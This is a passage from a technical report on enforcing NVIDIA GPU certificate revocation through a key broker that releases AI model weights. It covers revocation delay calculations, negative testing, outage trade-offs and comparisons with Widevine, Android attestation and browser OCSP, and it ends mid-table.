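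The lifetime of tokens from NVIDIA's own service seems to be unpublished. A developer can calculate it from a token by subtracting the issue time, `iat`, from the expiry time, `exp`. The broker can also set a shorter limit by rejecting any token issued more than, say, five minutes ago. If the broker requests the result itself and uses it immediately, *T* is close to zero.

### Three worked cases

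The table applies the formula to three policies for the hospital's server. The 24-hour status age assumes that device certificates match NVIDIA's sample, and the five-minute token lifetime comes from Intel's sample.

| Part of the delay | Live status checks, one-hour lease | Daily caching, weekly lease | Single release, no further attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication (*P*) | 1 hour (assumed) | 1 hour (assumed) | 1 hour (assumed) |
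| Status age (*C*) | 0 | 24 hours | 0 |
| Token lifetime (*T*) | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Key lease (*L*) | 1 hour (chosen) | 7 days (chosen) | 90 days until a restart (assumed) |
| **Worst case (*D*)** | **2 hours 5 minutes** | **8 days 1 hour 5 minutes** | **90 days 1 hour 5 minutes** |

In the third case, 90 days is only a guess at how often the contractor restarts the server. If the contractor never restarts it, the delay has no upper limit.

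With a one-hour lease, replacing Intel's five-minute token lifetime with the eight hours in Microsoft's sample would raise the worst case from about two hours to ten. With a week-long lease, the same change would lengthen the worst case by less than 5 per cent, and the developer would gain far more by shortening the lease.

If NVIDIA revokes the GPU at a random point in the lease, the average delay is half the lease, which is 30 minutes in the first case and three and a half days in the second.

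The extra day for caching in the second case applies only if the cache already contains an answer about that GPU. If a server attests once a week, last week's answer will normally have expired, so the verifier will query NVIDIA again. But if the server attests just before the revocation and the contractor restarts it 23 hours later, the verifier could use the stored "good" answer, and the server would get another full week. A shared cache that refreshes every day could have the same effect without a restart.

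### Caching and the nonce

The nonce in a status query to NVIDIA's responder is separate from the one the verifier sends to the GPU. A broker that checked only the GPU's nonce could accept a new report with a status response signed the day before.

A stored answer can never match a new OCSP nonce, so the developer has to choose between caching answers and requiring a matching nonce. Ito and colleagues favour caching, so they advise clients to leave the nonce out and judge an answer by its validity period. A client that sends a nonce should not normally reject an answer just because the answer lacks one.

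That advice suits systems with hundreds of millions of certificates, but it would be risky in the hospital's data centre. If the status query crosses the contractor's network, the contractor could intercept it and return yesterday's "good" answer, which has no nonce. A verifier that followed the advice would accept it, so a supposedly live check would have a *C* of 24 hours instead of zero.

Ito and colleagues make an exception when a client can tell that the responder supports nonces. The client must then reject any answer without the expected nonce. NVIDIA's responder seems to support them. NVIDIA's documentation indicates that the local verifier sends an OCSP nonce by default, and Intel's sample token records a nonce match for each GPU's certificate chain. A developer who wants live checks should therefore require a match, as the policy for the eight-GPU server does.

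NVIDIA's SDK includes a caching client that keeps each answer for a configured time or until the answer's "Next Update" time, whichever comes first. A ten-minute setting limits only how long the client itself keeps an answer. If the client gets its answers from another cache, such as Trust Outpost, an answer may already be 20 hours old when it arrives, so *C* could still approach 24 hours.

A good compromise would be to cache the status of the certificates that many GPUs share and query the Device Identity Certificate live, since the revocation of a single diverted chip appears there. The developer would probably have to write this itself, because NVIDIA's caching client has settings only for the size of the cache and how long it keeps answers, and the claims contain only one nonce result for the GPU's whole chain.

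Caching also requires an accurate clock. Ito and colleagues warn that a client with a slow clock may accept an expired "good" answer for a revoked certificate. They let clients tolerate small clock differences, and suggest that a system without good time synchronisation might have to allow up to a day, which would double the life of a 24-hour answer. A virtual machine usually gets the time from its host or over the network, and the contractor controls both, so the developer should run the verifier elsewhere or use an authenticated time source.

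### What an air-gapped site can know

An air-gapped site can check certificates only against the revocation data someone last brought in. If NVIDIA's revocation responses are valid for 24 hours, someone would have to bring in new ones every day. NVIDIA expects verification to fail when revocation data are missing or have expired. A site that follows this rule but imports data once a month could restart its server on only about one day a month. The rule would not affect a server already running without a lease. It could therefore keep a legitimate hospital's server offline after a power cut while a diverted GPU that never restarted kept working.

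The alternative is to accept expired answers up to some maximum age. With monthly deliveries and a weekly lease, *C* would be about 30 days and the worst case about 37 days. NVIDIA does not state how often a customer must refresh Trust Outpost, so the developer should put a maximum age in its contract and its policy.

OCSP is also awkward to use offline because each answer covers particular certificates. Someone has to collect an answer for every GPU at the site, and a replacement GPU has no stored answer until the next delivery. A certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed list of all the certificates an issuer has revoked, avoids this problem. AMD publishes one for each of its processor lines. *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment*, a manual from the confidential-computing company Anjuna, describes how an operator loads AMD's list into a local cache, which Anjuna's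 software checks at every attestation. A similar list of revoked GPUs would let a site check any replacement immediately, though the list would be only as recent as the last delivery.

Ito and colleagues describe another option, stapling, in which a device supplies a signed answer about its own status. The contractor could fetch these answers on a connected computer and send them to the broker with the GPU evidence. The contractor could not forge a "good" answer, but it could send an old one that had not yet expired.

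The developer should probably not release the key for a high-value model to a fully air-gapped site unless it is willing to accept a delay of weeks before a revocation takes effect. A connection that allows only attestation traffic would remove most of the delay, if the hospital's security rules permit it.

### Short leases and lost service

Some products already repeat attestation while a job runs. NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI Deployment Guide* covers software that lets several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. Its sample configuration checks attestation every 120 seconds, uses tokens that last 100 seconds, and stops the job if a check fails. If each check included a live query of GPU status, a job using a revoked GPU would stop within 220 seconds of the revocation being published. But the sample configuration attests only the AMD processor, so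 a developer would have to add GPU attestation to detect a revoked GPU.

Frequent renewal makes the model depend on the verifier being available. Suppose the hospital's server has a one-hour lease and renews it every 30 minutes. When the verifier goes down, the server has between 30 and 60 minutes left on its lease. An outage longer than an hour would therefore stop the model at every site with the same arrangement, including sites where all the GPUs are legitimate.

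The developer can reduce this risk by renewing the lease much more often than required. For example, the server could attest every hour but have a 24-hour lease. If the verifier reports "revoked", the software stops the model immediately. If the software cannot get an answer, the model keeps running until the lease ends.

If *R* is the time between renewals, the worst case when the connection works is *P* + *C* + *T* + *R*. With live checks and the same assumptions as before, that is 2 hours 5 minutes, as with a one-hour lease, but the hospital can now keep running the model through a 23-hour outage.

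The contractor could exploit this by blocking the renewals, which would keep the GPU running until the lease ends. The worst case is then *P* + *C* + *T* + *L*, or 25 hours 5 minutes. That delay seems acceptable if it keeps a hospital's system running. NVIDIA may take months to discover a diversion, so stopping the GPU a day sooner would make little difference. A lease of an hour or less makes more sense when the revocation is for a security flaw that could expose the weights.

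The developer could also let a GPU finish its lease after a "revoked" answer, to give the hospital time to contest a mistake. This would be reasonable for a dispute over a sale, but not for a compromised identity key.

### What stops a server that ignores the end of its lease

The broker cannot delete the key inside the virtual machine, so the software running there has to stop itself. Under the Weight Custody Manifest, as Siddique explains in the Agentic AI Foundation article, the software must renew its authorisation on schedule or stop serving the model and wipe the key. Each renewal should require new GPU evidence and a new status check, because checking only the customer's account would not detect a revoked GPU.

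Attestation makes it hard for the contractor to remove the lease, because the code that enforces it is part of the developer's signed image. This protection depends on how secure the approved software is, since someone who found a way to run their own code in the virtual machine after attestation could disable the timer or copy the weights.

The timer also needs a reliable clock, because a contractor who could slow it could stretch a one-day lease into a week. If the processor has a timer that the host cannot alter, the software should use it to measure the lease.

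The software has to remove the weights as well as the key, because the GPUs don't need the key once the server has decrypted the weights. Siddique cautions that changing a program's state in Python does not prove that it has erased anything from memory. The simplest solution is for the virtual machine to shut itself down, since it would then need a new key to restart the model.

Setting the GPU's ready state to zero could provide a further barrier. According to NVIDIA, if software does this after attestation, the GPU driver fails to load until someone resets the whole virtual machine. NVIDIA presents this as a mistake to avoid, but the developer's software could do it deliberately when a lease ends. The software in the virtual machine would still have to act, and the developer would need to test whether the change stops a model that is already running.

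## Testing the checkpoint and recognising its failures

A broker that has only handled healthy GPUs may still release the key to a revoked one. Someone judging the hospital's deployment therefore has to present the broker with cases it should refuse, which engineers call negative testing. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that negative testing could have caught many of the problems the security firm found in Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages in confidential virtual machines.

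*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes one of those problems, in which the software that verified certain files could fail silently and the main service would still start. Meta made the service depend on the check, and a test confirmed that it no longer starts when verification fails. A key broker could have the same fault if it recorded "revoked" in its log and released the key anyway.

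### An acceptance test for the broker

The test below assumes live status checks, version 3.0 of NVIDIA's claims and the policy for the eight-GPU server. The field names omit their common prefix, `x-nvidia-cert-`.

| Case presented | Expected decision | Log entry that proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Release | `ocsp-status` good; `ocsp-response-valid` and `ocsp-nonce-matches` true |
| Revoked | Deny | `status` and `ocsp-status` revoked, or error 5002 |
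| Suspended | Deny, unless a named person has approved an exception that is still in date | As for revoked, with a certificate hold as the reason |
| Unknown | Deny and alert someone | `status` invalid and `ocsp-status` unknown, or error 5003 |
| Expired certificate | Deny | `status` expired, or error 4011 |
| No answer | Dependency error, no key | Error 5001, or an OCSP server error from the SDK |
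| Stale answer (yesterday's "good") | Dependency error, no key | `ocsp-nonce-matches` false |
| Answer with a bad signature | Dependency error, no key, and alert someone | `ocsp-response-valid` false |

The tester should run the "good" case before and after each of the others. Otherwise, a broker that refuses everything because of a typo in its allowlist would appear to pass seven of the eight tests. The tester should count a refusal as a pass only if the log records the expected reason. If a firewall blocks the status query during the "revoked" test, for example, the broker will refuse the key, but the test won't show how it handles a revocation.

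If the policy allows caching, the tester should make the stale answer older than the policy's maximum age. The log will then need the times from the OCSP answer itself, which NVIDIA's claims do not include.

NVIDIA expects a deployment to audit attestation and key release without recording prompts, responses, weights or keys. For this test, each audit log entry should contain the time, the GPU's identifier, the status fields, the policy version and the decision. The tester should compare the entries with the key-management system's record of released keys and confirm that the virtual machine could not decrypt the weights after a refusal.

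With eight GPUs, the tester should repeat the "revoked" case with the revoked GPU in different positions, since software that looks up results by name may miss one GPU's result. If the deployment uses leases, the tester should also change the status to "revoked" while the model is running and time how long the model keeps answering.

The tester should also restart a working server and look for a new request in the broker's log. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes a design in which the virtual machine creates its own disk key and seals it in a virtual TPM, a software version of a security chip. The machine can then decrypt its disk after a restart without contacting anyone, and nobody outside can revoke the key. If the developer's image kept decrypted weights on such a disk, the deployment could pass every test in the table at first launch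 and never check a GPU again.

### Testing without a revoked GPU

Few developers will have a revoked GPU to test with, and NVIDIA does not appear to publish a test certificate that its responder reports as revoked. The quickest substitute is to write attestation results by hand, sign them with a test key and give them to a test copy of the broker. This tests the policy but not the verifier. Developers that use NVIDIA's hosted service have no other way to simulate a revoked GPU, because NVIDIA sends the status query itself.

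A developer that runs its own verifier can also simulate the status answers. OpenSSL, the cryptography toolkit that NVIDIA uses in its sample query, can act as a simple responder. It cannot sign answers as NVIDIA, so the developer has to build a test version of the verifier that accepts its own signing key. The test responder can then report a real, healthy GPU as good, revoked, suspended or unknown.

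The production verifier should reject all of those answers. Running it against the same responder tests the "bad signature" case and confirms that nobody has left the test key in the production software.

The tester can produce some cases without simulation, by blocking the connection to get no answer or replaying a recorded answer to get a stale one. A developer that can obtain a pre-release driver on hold, or a driver that NVIDIA has revoked, can trace a genuine status from NVIDIA's responder to the broker. That status will appear in the driver's certificate fields, so this test does not prove that the broker reads the GPU's fields.

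Simulation does not show whether NVIDIA can match a diverted GPU to the right certificate, how soon the responder would stop returning "good", or whether the hosted service would return a token or only an error. The best test would be for NVIDIA to put one of the developer's own GPUs on hold for a day and then lift the hold. NVIDIA does not seem to offer this publicly, but a large customer could ask for it in a contract.

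### Repaired GPUs that fail attestation

A legitimate GPU can also fail. In an undated advisory, NVIDIA describes a repair for certain Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. When diagnostics find a faulty memory channel, the repair permanently switches it off by programming fuses in the chip. The GPU then works normally, and the customer doesn't have to return it.

But the repair changes measurements that the verifier checks. Drivers before version 550.127.05 do not recognise the change as legitimate, so attestation fails with a measurement mismatch. NVIDIA lists five affected releases, from 550.54.14 to 550.113, and says the failures are not a security vulnerability. The record differs from that of a revocation:

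| Part of the record | Revoked GPU | Repaired GPU with an older driver |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate status | Revoked | Valid |
| OCSP status | Revoked | Good |
| Measurement result, `measres` | Success, or missing if the verifier stopped at the certificate | Fail |
| Hosted service's numbered error | 5002, if it returns an error | None listed for a mismatch |
| Local tool's message | Revocation validation failed for the GPU certificate chain | Runtime measurements do not match the reference values |
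| Remedy | NVIDIA corrects the status, or the owner replaces the GPU | Driver 550.127.05 or later |

The broker should still refuse the key, because altered firmware would also cause a mismatch. If the same GPU passes with a newer driver, the repair probably explains the mismatch.

In the hospital case, the driver is part of the developer's signed image, so the contractor cannot install the fix. The developer has to build and sign a new image and approve its measurements. A large jump in driver version could cause new problems. When CENSUS installed version 565 instead of the 550 series specified in the deployment guide, the virtual machine's operating system crashed. The memory fix is still in the 550 series, which should reduce that risk.

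NVIDIA's general advice could lead the contractor to discard a working GPU. If a mismatch persists in production mode with supported software, NVIDIA tells the user to stop using the system and find a replacement. The hosted service's newer claims also give less help with diagnosis. Version 1.0 listed the mismatched measurements with their actual and expected values, according to NVIDIA, but version 3.0 gives only success or failure. The local command-line tool still identifies the mismatched records by number.

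False refusals like these will probably be much more common than revocations for diversion, so staff may start treating every refusal as a fault and add exceptions to get the hospital running again. An alert that shows which check failed would make that mistake less likely.

### When the status service fails

NVIDIA's status page lists the hosted attestation service, the reference-value service and the OCSP service separately, so one could fail while the others work. If only OCSP fails, a local verifier can still check a GPU's signatures and measurements, but not whether NVIDIA has revoked the GPU.

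The OCSP service does not seem to have had a documented outage. Pingoru's *NVIDIA NGC Outage History*, a copy of NVIDIA's incident notices, lists 14 incidents on NGC, NVIDIA's cloud platform, between July 2025 and April 2026. None of the notices mentions an attestation service. The closest to an attestation outage is probably a 70-minute fault in NGC's core services, recorded in NVIDIA's *Issues with Core & Catalog service* (2026). Customers create their attestation API keys through NGC accounts, so such a fault might affect attestation, but NVIDIA did not report that this one had.

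The lengths of these incidents are still useful for planning. Suppose the developer has 1,000 servers at customers' sites, each restarts at random about once every 90 days, and the broker fails closed. The table gives the expected number of servers that would lose the model if the OCSP service failed for 70 minutes, or for 22 hours 52 minutes, the longest incident on Pingoru's list.

| Policy | 70-minute outage | Outage of 22 hours 52 minutes |
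|---|---|---|
| Single release, no lease | 0.5 | 11 |
| One-hour lease, renewed every 30 minutes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 24-hour lease, renewed every hour | 0.5 | 11 |

With the one-hour lease, even the shorter outage would stop every server for 10 to 40 minutes, plus the time to reload the model. With the 24-hour lease, every running server would have at least 23 hours left when the outage began, so only servers that restarted would fail. Many more servers would fail if the outage coincided with a power cut or a security update that restarted many machines at once. The servers should also wait for random intervals before retrying, or 8,000 GPUs might all request attestation at the same moment when the service returned.

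Failing open would avoid this loss of service, which is why web browsers often ignore revocation checks that don't complete. But the contractor could then fake an outage by blocking the status query, and the checkpoint would never refuse a diverted GPU.

As a compromise, the developer could send its own status query from a network the contractor doesn't control. If that query also fails, a named person could let the broker release keys for a few hours to GPUs that had a "good" status within the past week. A recently revoked GPU might receive keys, but the contractor could not trigger the exception on its own.

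If the responder's certificate expired, the responder would still reply, but verifiers would reject its signatures, and retrying would not help. In the log, `ocsp-response-valid` would turn false for every customer's GPUs at about the same time.

The responder certificate in NVIDIA's sample expired on 31 October 2026. NVIDIA presumably replaced the certificate in use before then, but a verifier set to trust only the old certificate, and not its issuer, would have stopped accepting the responder's answers. The developer can test for this by giving its simulated responder an expired certificate.

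### Independent evaluations

CENSUS, a security company in Athens, tested Intel TDX with NVIDIA's H100 on early-access Google Cloud machines and published its results in April 2025. Intel's composite attestation did not work there because of compatibility problems, so CENSUS linked the processor and GPU checks itself. The server put the client's nonce and a hash of its own certificate into the processor's evidence. The client checked that evidence, then used the same certificate to recognise the server when requesting GPU attestation. This tied the GPU result to the attested machine. However, the server generated the GPU's nonce, so the client had to trust the server's software to request a fresh report.

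The main attestation procedures worked as CENSUS expected. But the GPU's report covers the firmware and does not establish that the driver is genuine, so the processor's attestation has to cover the driver. CENSUS also found a bug in Intel's attestation service, considered it non-malicious, and reported it to Intel. CENSUS advises clients to compare each token with the original evidence, because a client that accepts the token alone is trusting the service instead of the hardware.

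Hess and colleagues, six consultants from Trail of Bits, spent 12 engineer-weeks reviewing Meta's system in February 2025, with full access to the source code. The system uses AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. They found that its language-model servers did not verify GPU attestation at all. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists this among eight high-severity findings out of 28.

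Meta fixed the problem by having the virtual machine check the GPUs and the switches between them before it starts the main service. It built the reference values into the software image and left revocation checking for later. In the October 2026 update of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), the virtual machine shuts down if the GPU check fails, but the listed steps still do not include checking the certificate's status, so a revoked GPU might pass. Meta runs its own data centres and has less reason to worry about diverted chips, but a developer who bought a system with "GPU attestation" could easily assume that it included revocation checking.

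NCC Group (2025) assessed the same system and reported 21 findings. It noted that the system's guarantees depend mainly on AMD's and NVIDIA's confidential-computing technologies, which it described as recent, with "imperfect track records".

Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s, but their setup allowed them to assign only one to a confidential virtual machine. Their study therefore does not show how the hospital's eight-GPU server would behave. None of these evaluations appears to have included a GPU with a revoked certificate, so the acceptance test would cover a case that outside reviewers have not.

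### When the suspect owns the machine

*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) discusses research since 2025 showing that someone with physical access to the hardware can forge attestation evidence. The hospital's contractor owns the servers and can work on them in private for as long as it likes. If it could forge evidence from an approved GPU, the verifier would query that GPU's certificate and correctly receive "good". The broker would then release the key to a machine containing the diverted chip, even though the deployment could pass every test in the table.

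Revocation should therefore stop a buyer who doesn't know a diverted chip's history, or a company without the skill to attack its own hardware. It is much weaker against a well-funded smuggling operation that wants a particular model.

Chip manufacturers have generally responded by excluding such attacks from what their products promise to prevent, though their marketing does not always make this clear. According to the same article, NVIDIA has claimed protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", although its threat model does not promise to stop physical attacks. Gu and colleagues describe a narrower scope, which includes attackers with physical access to the host but excludes sophisticated physical attacks. A developer should ask the manufacturer which attacks it excludes before sending valuable weights to a suspect's premises.

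Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta keep chain-of-custody records for its processors, lock servers in enclosures with tamper-evident seals, and issue its own certificates to approved machines. Meta now records each machine's identity when it first enrols and publishes fingerprints of the processors' certificates in an external log. Hess and colleagues considered this a partial solution, because it does not fully establish where a processor came from or whether anyone has tampered with it.

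Those measures suit a company protecting its own data centre from a dishonest employee. In the hospital case, the contractor would be guarding the servers against itself, so the developer would need someone independent to install and inspect the seals. For its most valuable models, the developer would do better to serve the hospital from a data centre that the contractor cannot enter.

The broker can also look for the same GPU identity at two sites at once, which would suggest that someone had copied it. This works only if both sites request keys from the same developer, or if developers share their records.

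A physical fingerprint might eventually provide another check. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measured small differences in how quickly parts of a GPU reach its memory, which does not require a key from the manufacturer. They tested the method on five rented GPUs and told two of them apart with 100 per cent accuracy. Those two were different products, and Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the harder task of separating two GPUs of the same model. They also acknowledge that a host with physical control can refuse to run the test. In the hospital case, the developer would have to record each GPU's fingerprint before the contractor received the server.

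## How well service providers have enforced device revocation before

Nobody appears to have published figures on how often key brokers refuse revoked GPUs. But three older systems are similar in that one party publishes revocations and others decide whether to act on them.

| System | Who publishes | Who refuses | What refusing protects | What refusing can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video licensing | Google or Microsoft | The licence server of a streaming service | Films and series, from copying | Subscribers with old devices |
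| Android attestation | Google | The app maker's server | Accounts and payments, from fraud | Users whose phones fail the check |
| Web certificates | Certificate authorities | The browser | Users, from impostor websites | Users who switch to a browser that still opens the site |
| GPU key release | NVIDIA | The developer's key broker | The weights, or a rule against diverted chips | A customer's business |

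### Video licensing

A streaming service sends its films encrypted, and a licence server releases the decryption key to a protected module on the viewer's device. Google's system for this is Widevine, and Microsoft's is PlayReady. The licence server does much the same job as the developer's key broker.

Google publishes a signed list with the status of each device model's certificate. According to Axinom's *Device Certificate Status List*, written for companies that run Axinom's licence server themselves, the server treats a model missing from the list as unknown and rejects it by default. A server with an outdated list may therefore reject a newly released phone, and complaints from the phone's owner give the operator a reason to update the list even if it cares little about revocation.

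Google revokes individual devices daily and whole device series once a month, according to Axinom's *DRM Announcements*. It gives more notice for old browser software, which users can fix by updating. For example, it released a new Widevine module with Chrome 142 on 28 October 2025 and scheduled all earlier modules to be revoked on 20 January 2026, 12 weeks later. Microsoft requires companies with PlayReady servers to refresh their revocation lists once a week, according to its *What is PlayReady Revocation*. A revoked device could therefore keep getting licences for up to a week after Microsoft lists it.

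Both systems let a service overrule some revocations. DoveRunner's *ErrorCode 7110 7115 7116 Widevine device or browser revocation errors* says that the licensing supplier's customers can issue a licence to a revoked device by setting `override_device_revocation` to "true", unless Google has permanently withdrawn the device. The override is off by default. In *ErrorCode 7110*, Patil gives user convenience on certain Android devices as a reason to turn it on. Since version 4.3 of its server software, Microsoft has let services ignore chosen entries on its revocation list. Microsoft suggests this for companies that both produce and distribute content, which would be risking their own films rather than another studio's.

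*WideLeak*, a 2022 paper by Patat, Sabt and Fouque, tested how ten streaming apps treated an old device. They installed the apps on a Nexus 5, a phone from 2013 that no longer received updates, logged in with valid accounts and tried to play a video. Disney+, HBO Max and Starz refused. Netflix, Hulu, myCanal, Showtime, OCS and Salto played it through Widevine, and Amazon Prime Video played it through its own protection system. The phone could not get high-definition video from any of them, because it had only software-based protection.

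Patat and colleagues conclude that many services care more about reaching customers than about applying Google's revocation rules. But they inferred from the three refusals that Google had revoked the phone, and those services might have been applying stricter rules of their own. The experiment also covered only one phone model. It shows that services treated the same phone differently, but three refusals out of ten don't reliably show how often services enforce revocation.

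Other evidence shows that licence servers do refuse devices. After Google revoked old browser modules on 31 October 2024, Johannes Jauch, who manages Axinom's licensing product, reported more rejected licences than usual but gave no number.

Servers have also enforced a mistaken revocation. In June 2021 Google revoked a certificate that many phones with Android 10 and 11 shared. DRMtoday, a licensing supplier, saw a large number of requests fail and had to ask Google whether this was intentional, according to its notices, which are reproduced in Pingoru's *DRMtoday incident* (2021). Google reversed the revocation, and DRMtoday logged the last error about seven hours after its first notice.

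Streaming services also depend on Google's servers to issue Widevine certificates to devices. In November 2025 a fault in this service stopped playback on some televisions and Android devices. The outage lasted more than 25 hours, according to DoveRunner's *Widevine Provisioning Service Outage Causing WebOS and Android Error 6002 Resolved* (2025).

Google will close its free licence service for streaming companies on 13 April 2027, according to Axinom's *Widevine Cloud License Service Sunset* (2026). Companies that use it will have to run their own licence server or pay a supplier, so more of the refusals will depend on how other companies' servers handle Google's list.

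### Android's public status list

Android phones can sign evidence about their hardware and software with an attestation key. The maker of a banking app, for example, can check that evidence on its own server before approving a payment.

Google originally put the address of a certificate revocation list in each phone's attestation certificate. In 2019 it introduced a single public list for all attestation keys because it found the existing methods, including OCSP, too inflexible (Barnes and Willden, 2019, *Trust but verify attestation with revocation*). Each entry gives a certificate's serial number and its status, either `REVOKED` (permanent) or `SUSPENDED` (temporary). The separate names make software less likely to confuse the two than under OCSP.

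The list contains only certificates with a problem, so the absence of a serial number from it does not prove that a certificate is genuine, and the app maker must still check the signatures. According to Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, the Cache-Control header that comes with the list determines how often a server should check for updates. Between updates, the server can use its own copy to check any number of phones. Anyone can also count the entries and read the reasons Google gives, which is impossible with NVIDIA's responder.

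Google usually revokes a leaked key within several days of discovering the leak, but may wait longer if revoking it would affect many phones or if Google can securely give the phones new keys. Batches of older phones share an attestation key, so revoking one key makes many legitimate phones fail attestation, as A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* warns. Phones that launch with Android 16 get their keys from Google remotely, and Google can revoke a single phone's key, much as NVIDIA can revoke a single GPU's certificate.

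App makers can check the list themselves or use Play Integrity, a Google service that returns a verdict on the phone and the app. In *AttestLens*, MacDonald and Herwig (2026) searched the code of 125,421 Android apps for references to Play Integrity or its predecessor, SafetyNet. In every category examined, roughly 90 per cent of apps referred to neither. Only 321 of 12,847 banking apps (2.5 per cent) referred to Play Integrity, compared with 9.3 per cent of apps with at least a million downloads.

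About three-quarters of the banking apps that had any such check relied only on SafetyNet, which Google had shut down in January 2025. MacDonald and Herwig infer that these apps either did not need the result for their main functions or failed open when the service disappeared. Their count would not have included an app that checked Google's list directly, an approach that GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* describes as an alternative to Play Integrity. The figures therefore measure how many apps use Google's packaged services. Nobody seems to have measured how often apps refuse revoked phones.

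MacDonald and Herwig also found that most references to Play Integrity were only in third-party packages, such as Google's reCAPTCHA. Many app makers apparently got the check because it came with a package they wanted for another reason.

Chan, in *Store certificate revocation status locally*, describes a change that lets an Android phone complete an attestation check offline if it found all the certificates unrevoked within the past 30 days. The change also skips the revocation check for some recently issued certificates. A developer could apply the 30-day rule at an air-gapped hospital, where it would have the same effect as accepting month-old status answers. The exception for new certificates would be harder to justify, because a newly made GPU can also have been diverted.

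### Why browsers stopped waiting for an answer

When browsers checked whether a site's certificate had been revoked, missing answers caused more trouble than "revoked" ones. If a browser required a live status before opening a site, a fault at one certificate authority would block every site that used its certificates, and users would probably blame the browser. Hotel and airport networks posed a similar problem because they may block status queries until the user has logged in. Waiting for an answer also made pages load more slowly.

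Most browsers therefore came to accept a certificate when they could not get its revocation status. This made the check much less useful against network attackers, because someone who can redirect a user to an impostor site can usually block the status query too.

Website owners could make the check stricter by requesting a certificate with an extension called Must-Staple. A browser that supported the extension would reject the site unless the site supplied a recent signed status. But only a very small percentage of subscribers requested it, according to *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* by Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that issues free certificates. Owners who requested it risked their sites going offline, while much of the benefit went to visitors.

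The industry then moved away from live checks. In August 2023 the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, voted to make OCSP optional (zhullyb, 2025, *How's Mozilla CRLite going now*). Let's Encrypt turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes revocations only in lists. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, since each query could reveal which site a person at a particular IP address was visiting. The service was also expensive to run, handling about 340 billion requests a month at its peak earlier that year.

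Browser makers now collect revocation data themselves and send it to browsers in advance. Mozilla's version, CRLite, compresses this data into a small file that Firefox can search without contacting the certificate authority. An attacker no longer benefits from blocking a query when the user visits a site, but can still leave the browser with old data by blocking updates for long enough.

Let's Encrypt is also moving to 45-day certificates, according to de Wet's *45-day certificates from May, says Let's Encrypt after dismantling OCSP*. With certificates that short, an issuer can cut off a site by declining to renew its certificate, even if no browser checks for revocation. NVIDIA could not do this with its current GPU certificates, which last until the year 9999 in Intel's sample. It would need to issue a second, short-lived certificate that each GPU had to renew. A key lease has a similar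 effect, but the developer has to enforce it.

### How far the comparisons hold for GPUs

A developer has fewer customers than a streaming service, so refusing one puts a larger share of its income at risk. Suppose a streaming service has ten million subscribers, and 0.1 per cent of them watch only on a revoked phone model. Refusing those 10,000 people risks 0.1 per cent of its subscription income, and none of them can bargain individually. A developer with 50 equally large customers would risk 2 per cent of its income by refusing one, and that customer could complain directly to the developer's management. A developer will therefore be under more pressure to make an exception for a cluster than the streaming services that would not turn away old phones.

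But having few customers also makes it easier to enforce revocation carefully. A streaming service cannot investigate 10,000 phones, so it is likely to make an exception for the whole phone model. The developer can call the hospital, find out which GPU failed and make an exception for only that GPU, for a week. It can also limit service instead of refusing it entirely, as the streaming services did by sending the old phone only lower-quality video. For example, it could release an older, less valuable AI model to a suspended GPU.

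The comparison with AI chips is weakest on the reason for revocation. Google revokes devices mainly because of leaked keys, insecure software or the end of support, so a service that refuses them protects its films or its users' accounts. Model weights can be as secure on a diverted GPU as on any other, so refusing one may not bring the same benefit. These systems therefore provide little evidence that companies will turn away paying customers because of where their hardware came from.

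The importance of default settings probably does carry over, because it depends on how people configure software, not on how many customers they have. Few website owners chose Must-Staple and few app makers added attestation, whereas Widevine rejects revoked devices by default, and suppliers saw the resulting refusals. The comparison is imperfect because many apps don't need attestation. The documented default policies of Trustee and Intel Trust Authority have no separate test for a revoked GPU, and adding one would probably still achieve more than advising each developer to write their own.

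PlayReady is also a useful model for contracts. Microsoft requires server operators to refresh their revocation list every week, while NVIDIA's terms only require some customers to pass on revocations "promptly". NVIDIA could set a similar deadline in the licence for its attestation software. But the developer would still hold the model key, so NVIDIA could not prevent it from overriding a refusal, whereas Google can make a refusal final for a permanently withdrawn device.

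Browsers' reasons for accepting certificates when a revocation check gets no answer mostly do not apply to key release. A broker checks a chip's status only when a server starts or renews its lease, and a few seconds' delay hardly matters when a large model takes minutes to load. The developer can also run the broker on a network it controls, so the broker can fail closed, withholding keys when it gets no answer, more easily than a browser could. An on-site broker is more like a browser, because the contractor can block its queries.

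The volume of queries would not force NVIDIA to give up live checks either. If ten million GPUs each checked their own certificate's status every hour, NVIDIA would receive about 7.2 billion queries a month, roughly 2 per cent of Let's Encrypt's peak. A public list like Google's would still be useful alongside live checks, because it would show outsiders how many GPUs NVIDIA had revoked.

A mistake like the 2021 Widevine revocation would be more serious with GPUs. If NVIDIA wrongly revoked a Model Certificate, every broker that failed closed would refuse every server with that GPU model. Developers should set an alert for when many GPUs become "revoked" at once, and ask NVIDIA about it before any customer discards hardware.

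A broker that fails closed also stops working if NVIDIA retires or replaces the status service. Let's Encrypt announced the timetable for shutting down its OCSP service eight months in advance, yet some users of another certificate authority needed longer to adapt. Google Trust Services postponed its own removal of OCSP to 1 May 2026 at their request, according to its *OCSP Support Update* (2025). A developer should therefore ask NVIDIA for at least a year's notice, because updating the brokers and signed images at every customer's site could take months.

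## Whether model owners would become the enforcers of chip revocation

A key broker can refuse a diverted GPU only if its holder needs a key the broker controls. The hospital's contractor needs such a key to run the developer's licensed model. Many other uses of an AI chip require no key from anyone else, so the effect of revocation depends on what people do with diverted chips.

### Which uses need someone else's key

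| Use of the diverted GPU | Who holds a key it needs | Does it meet the checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|
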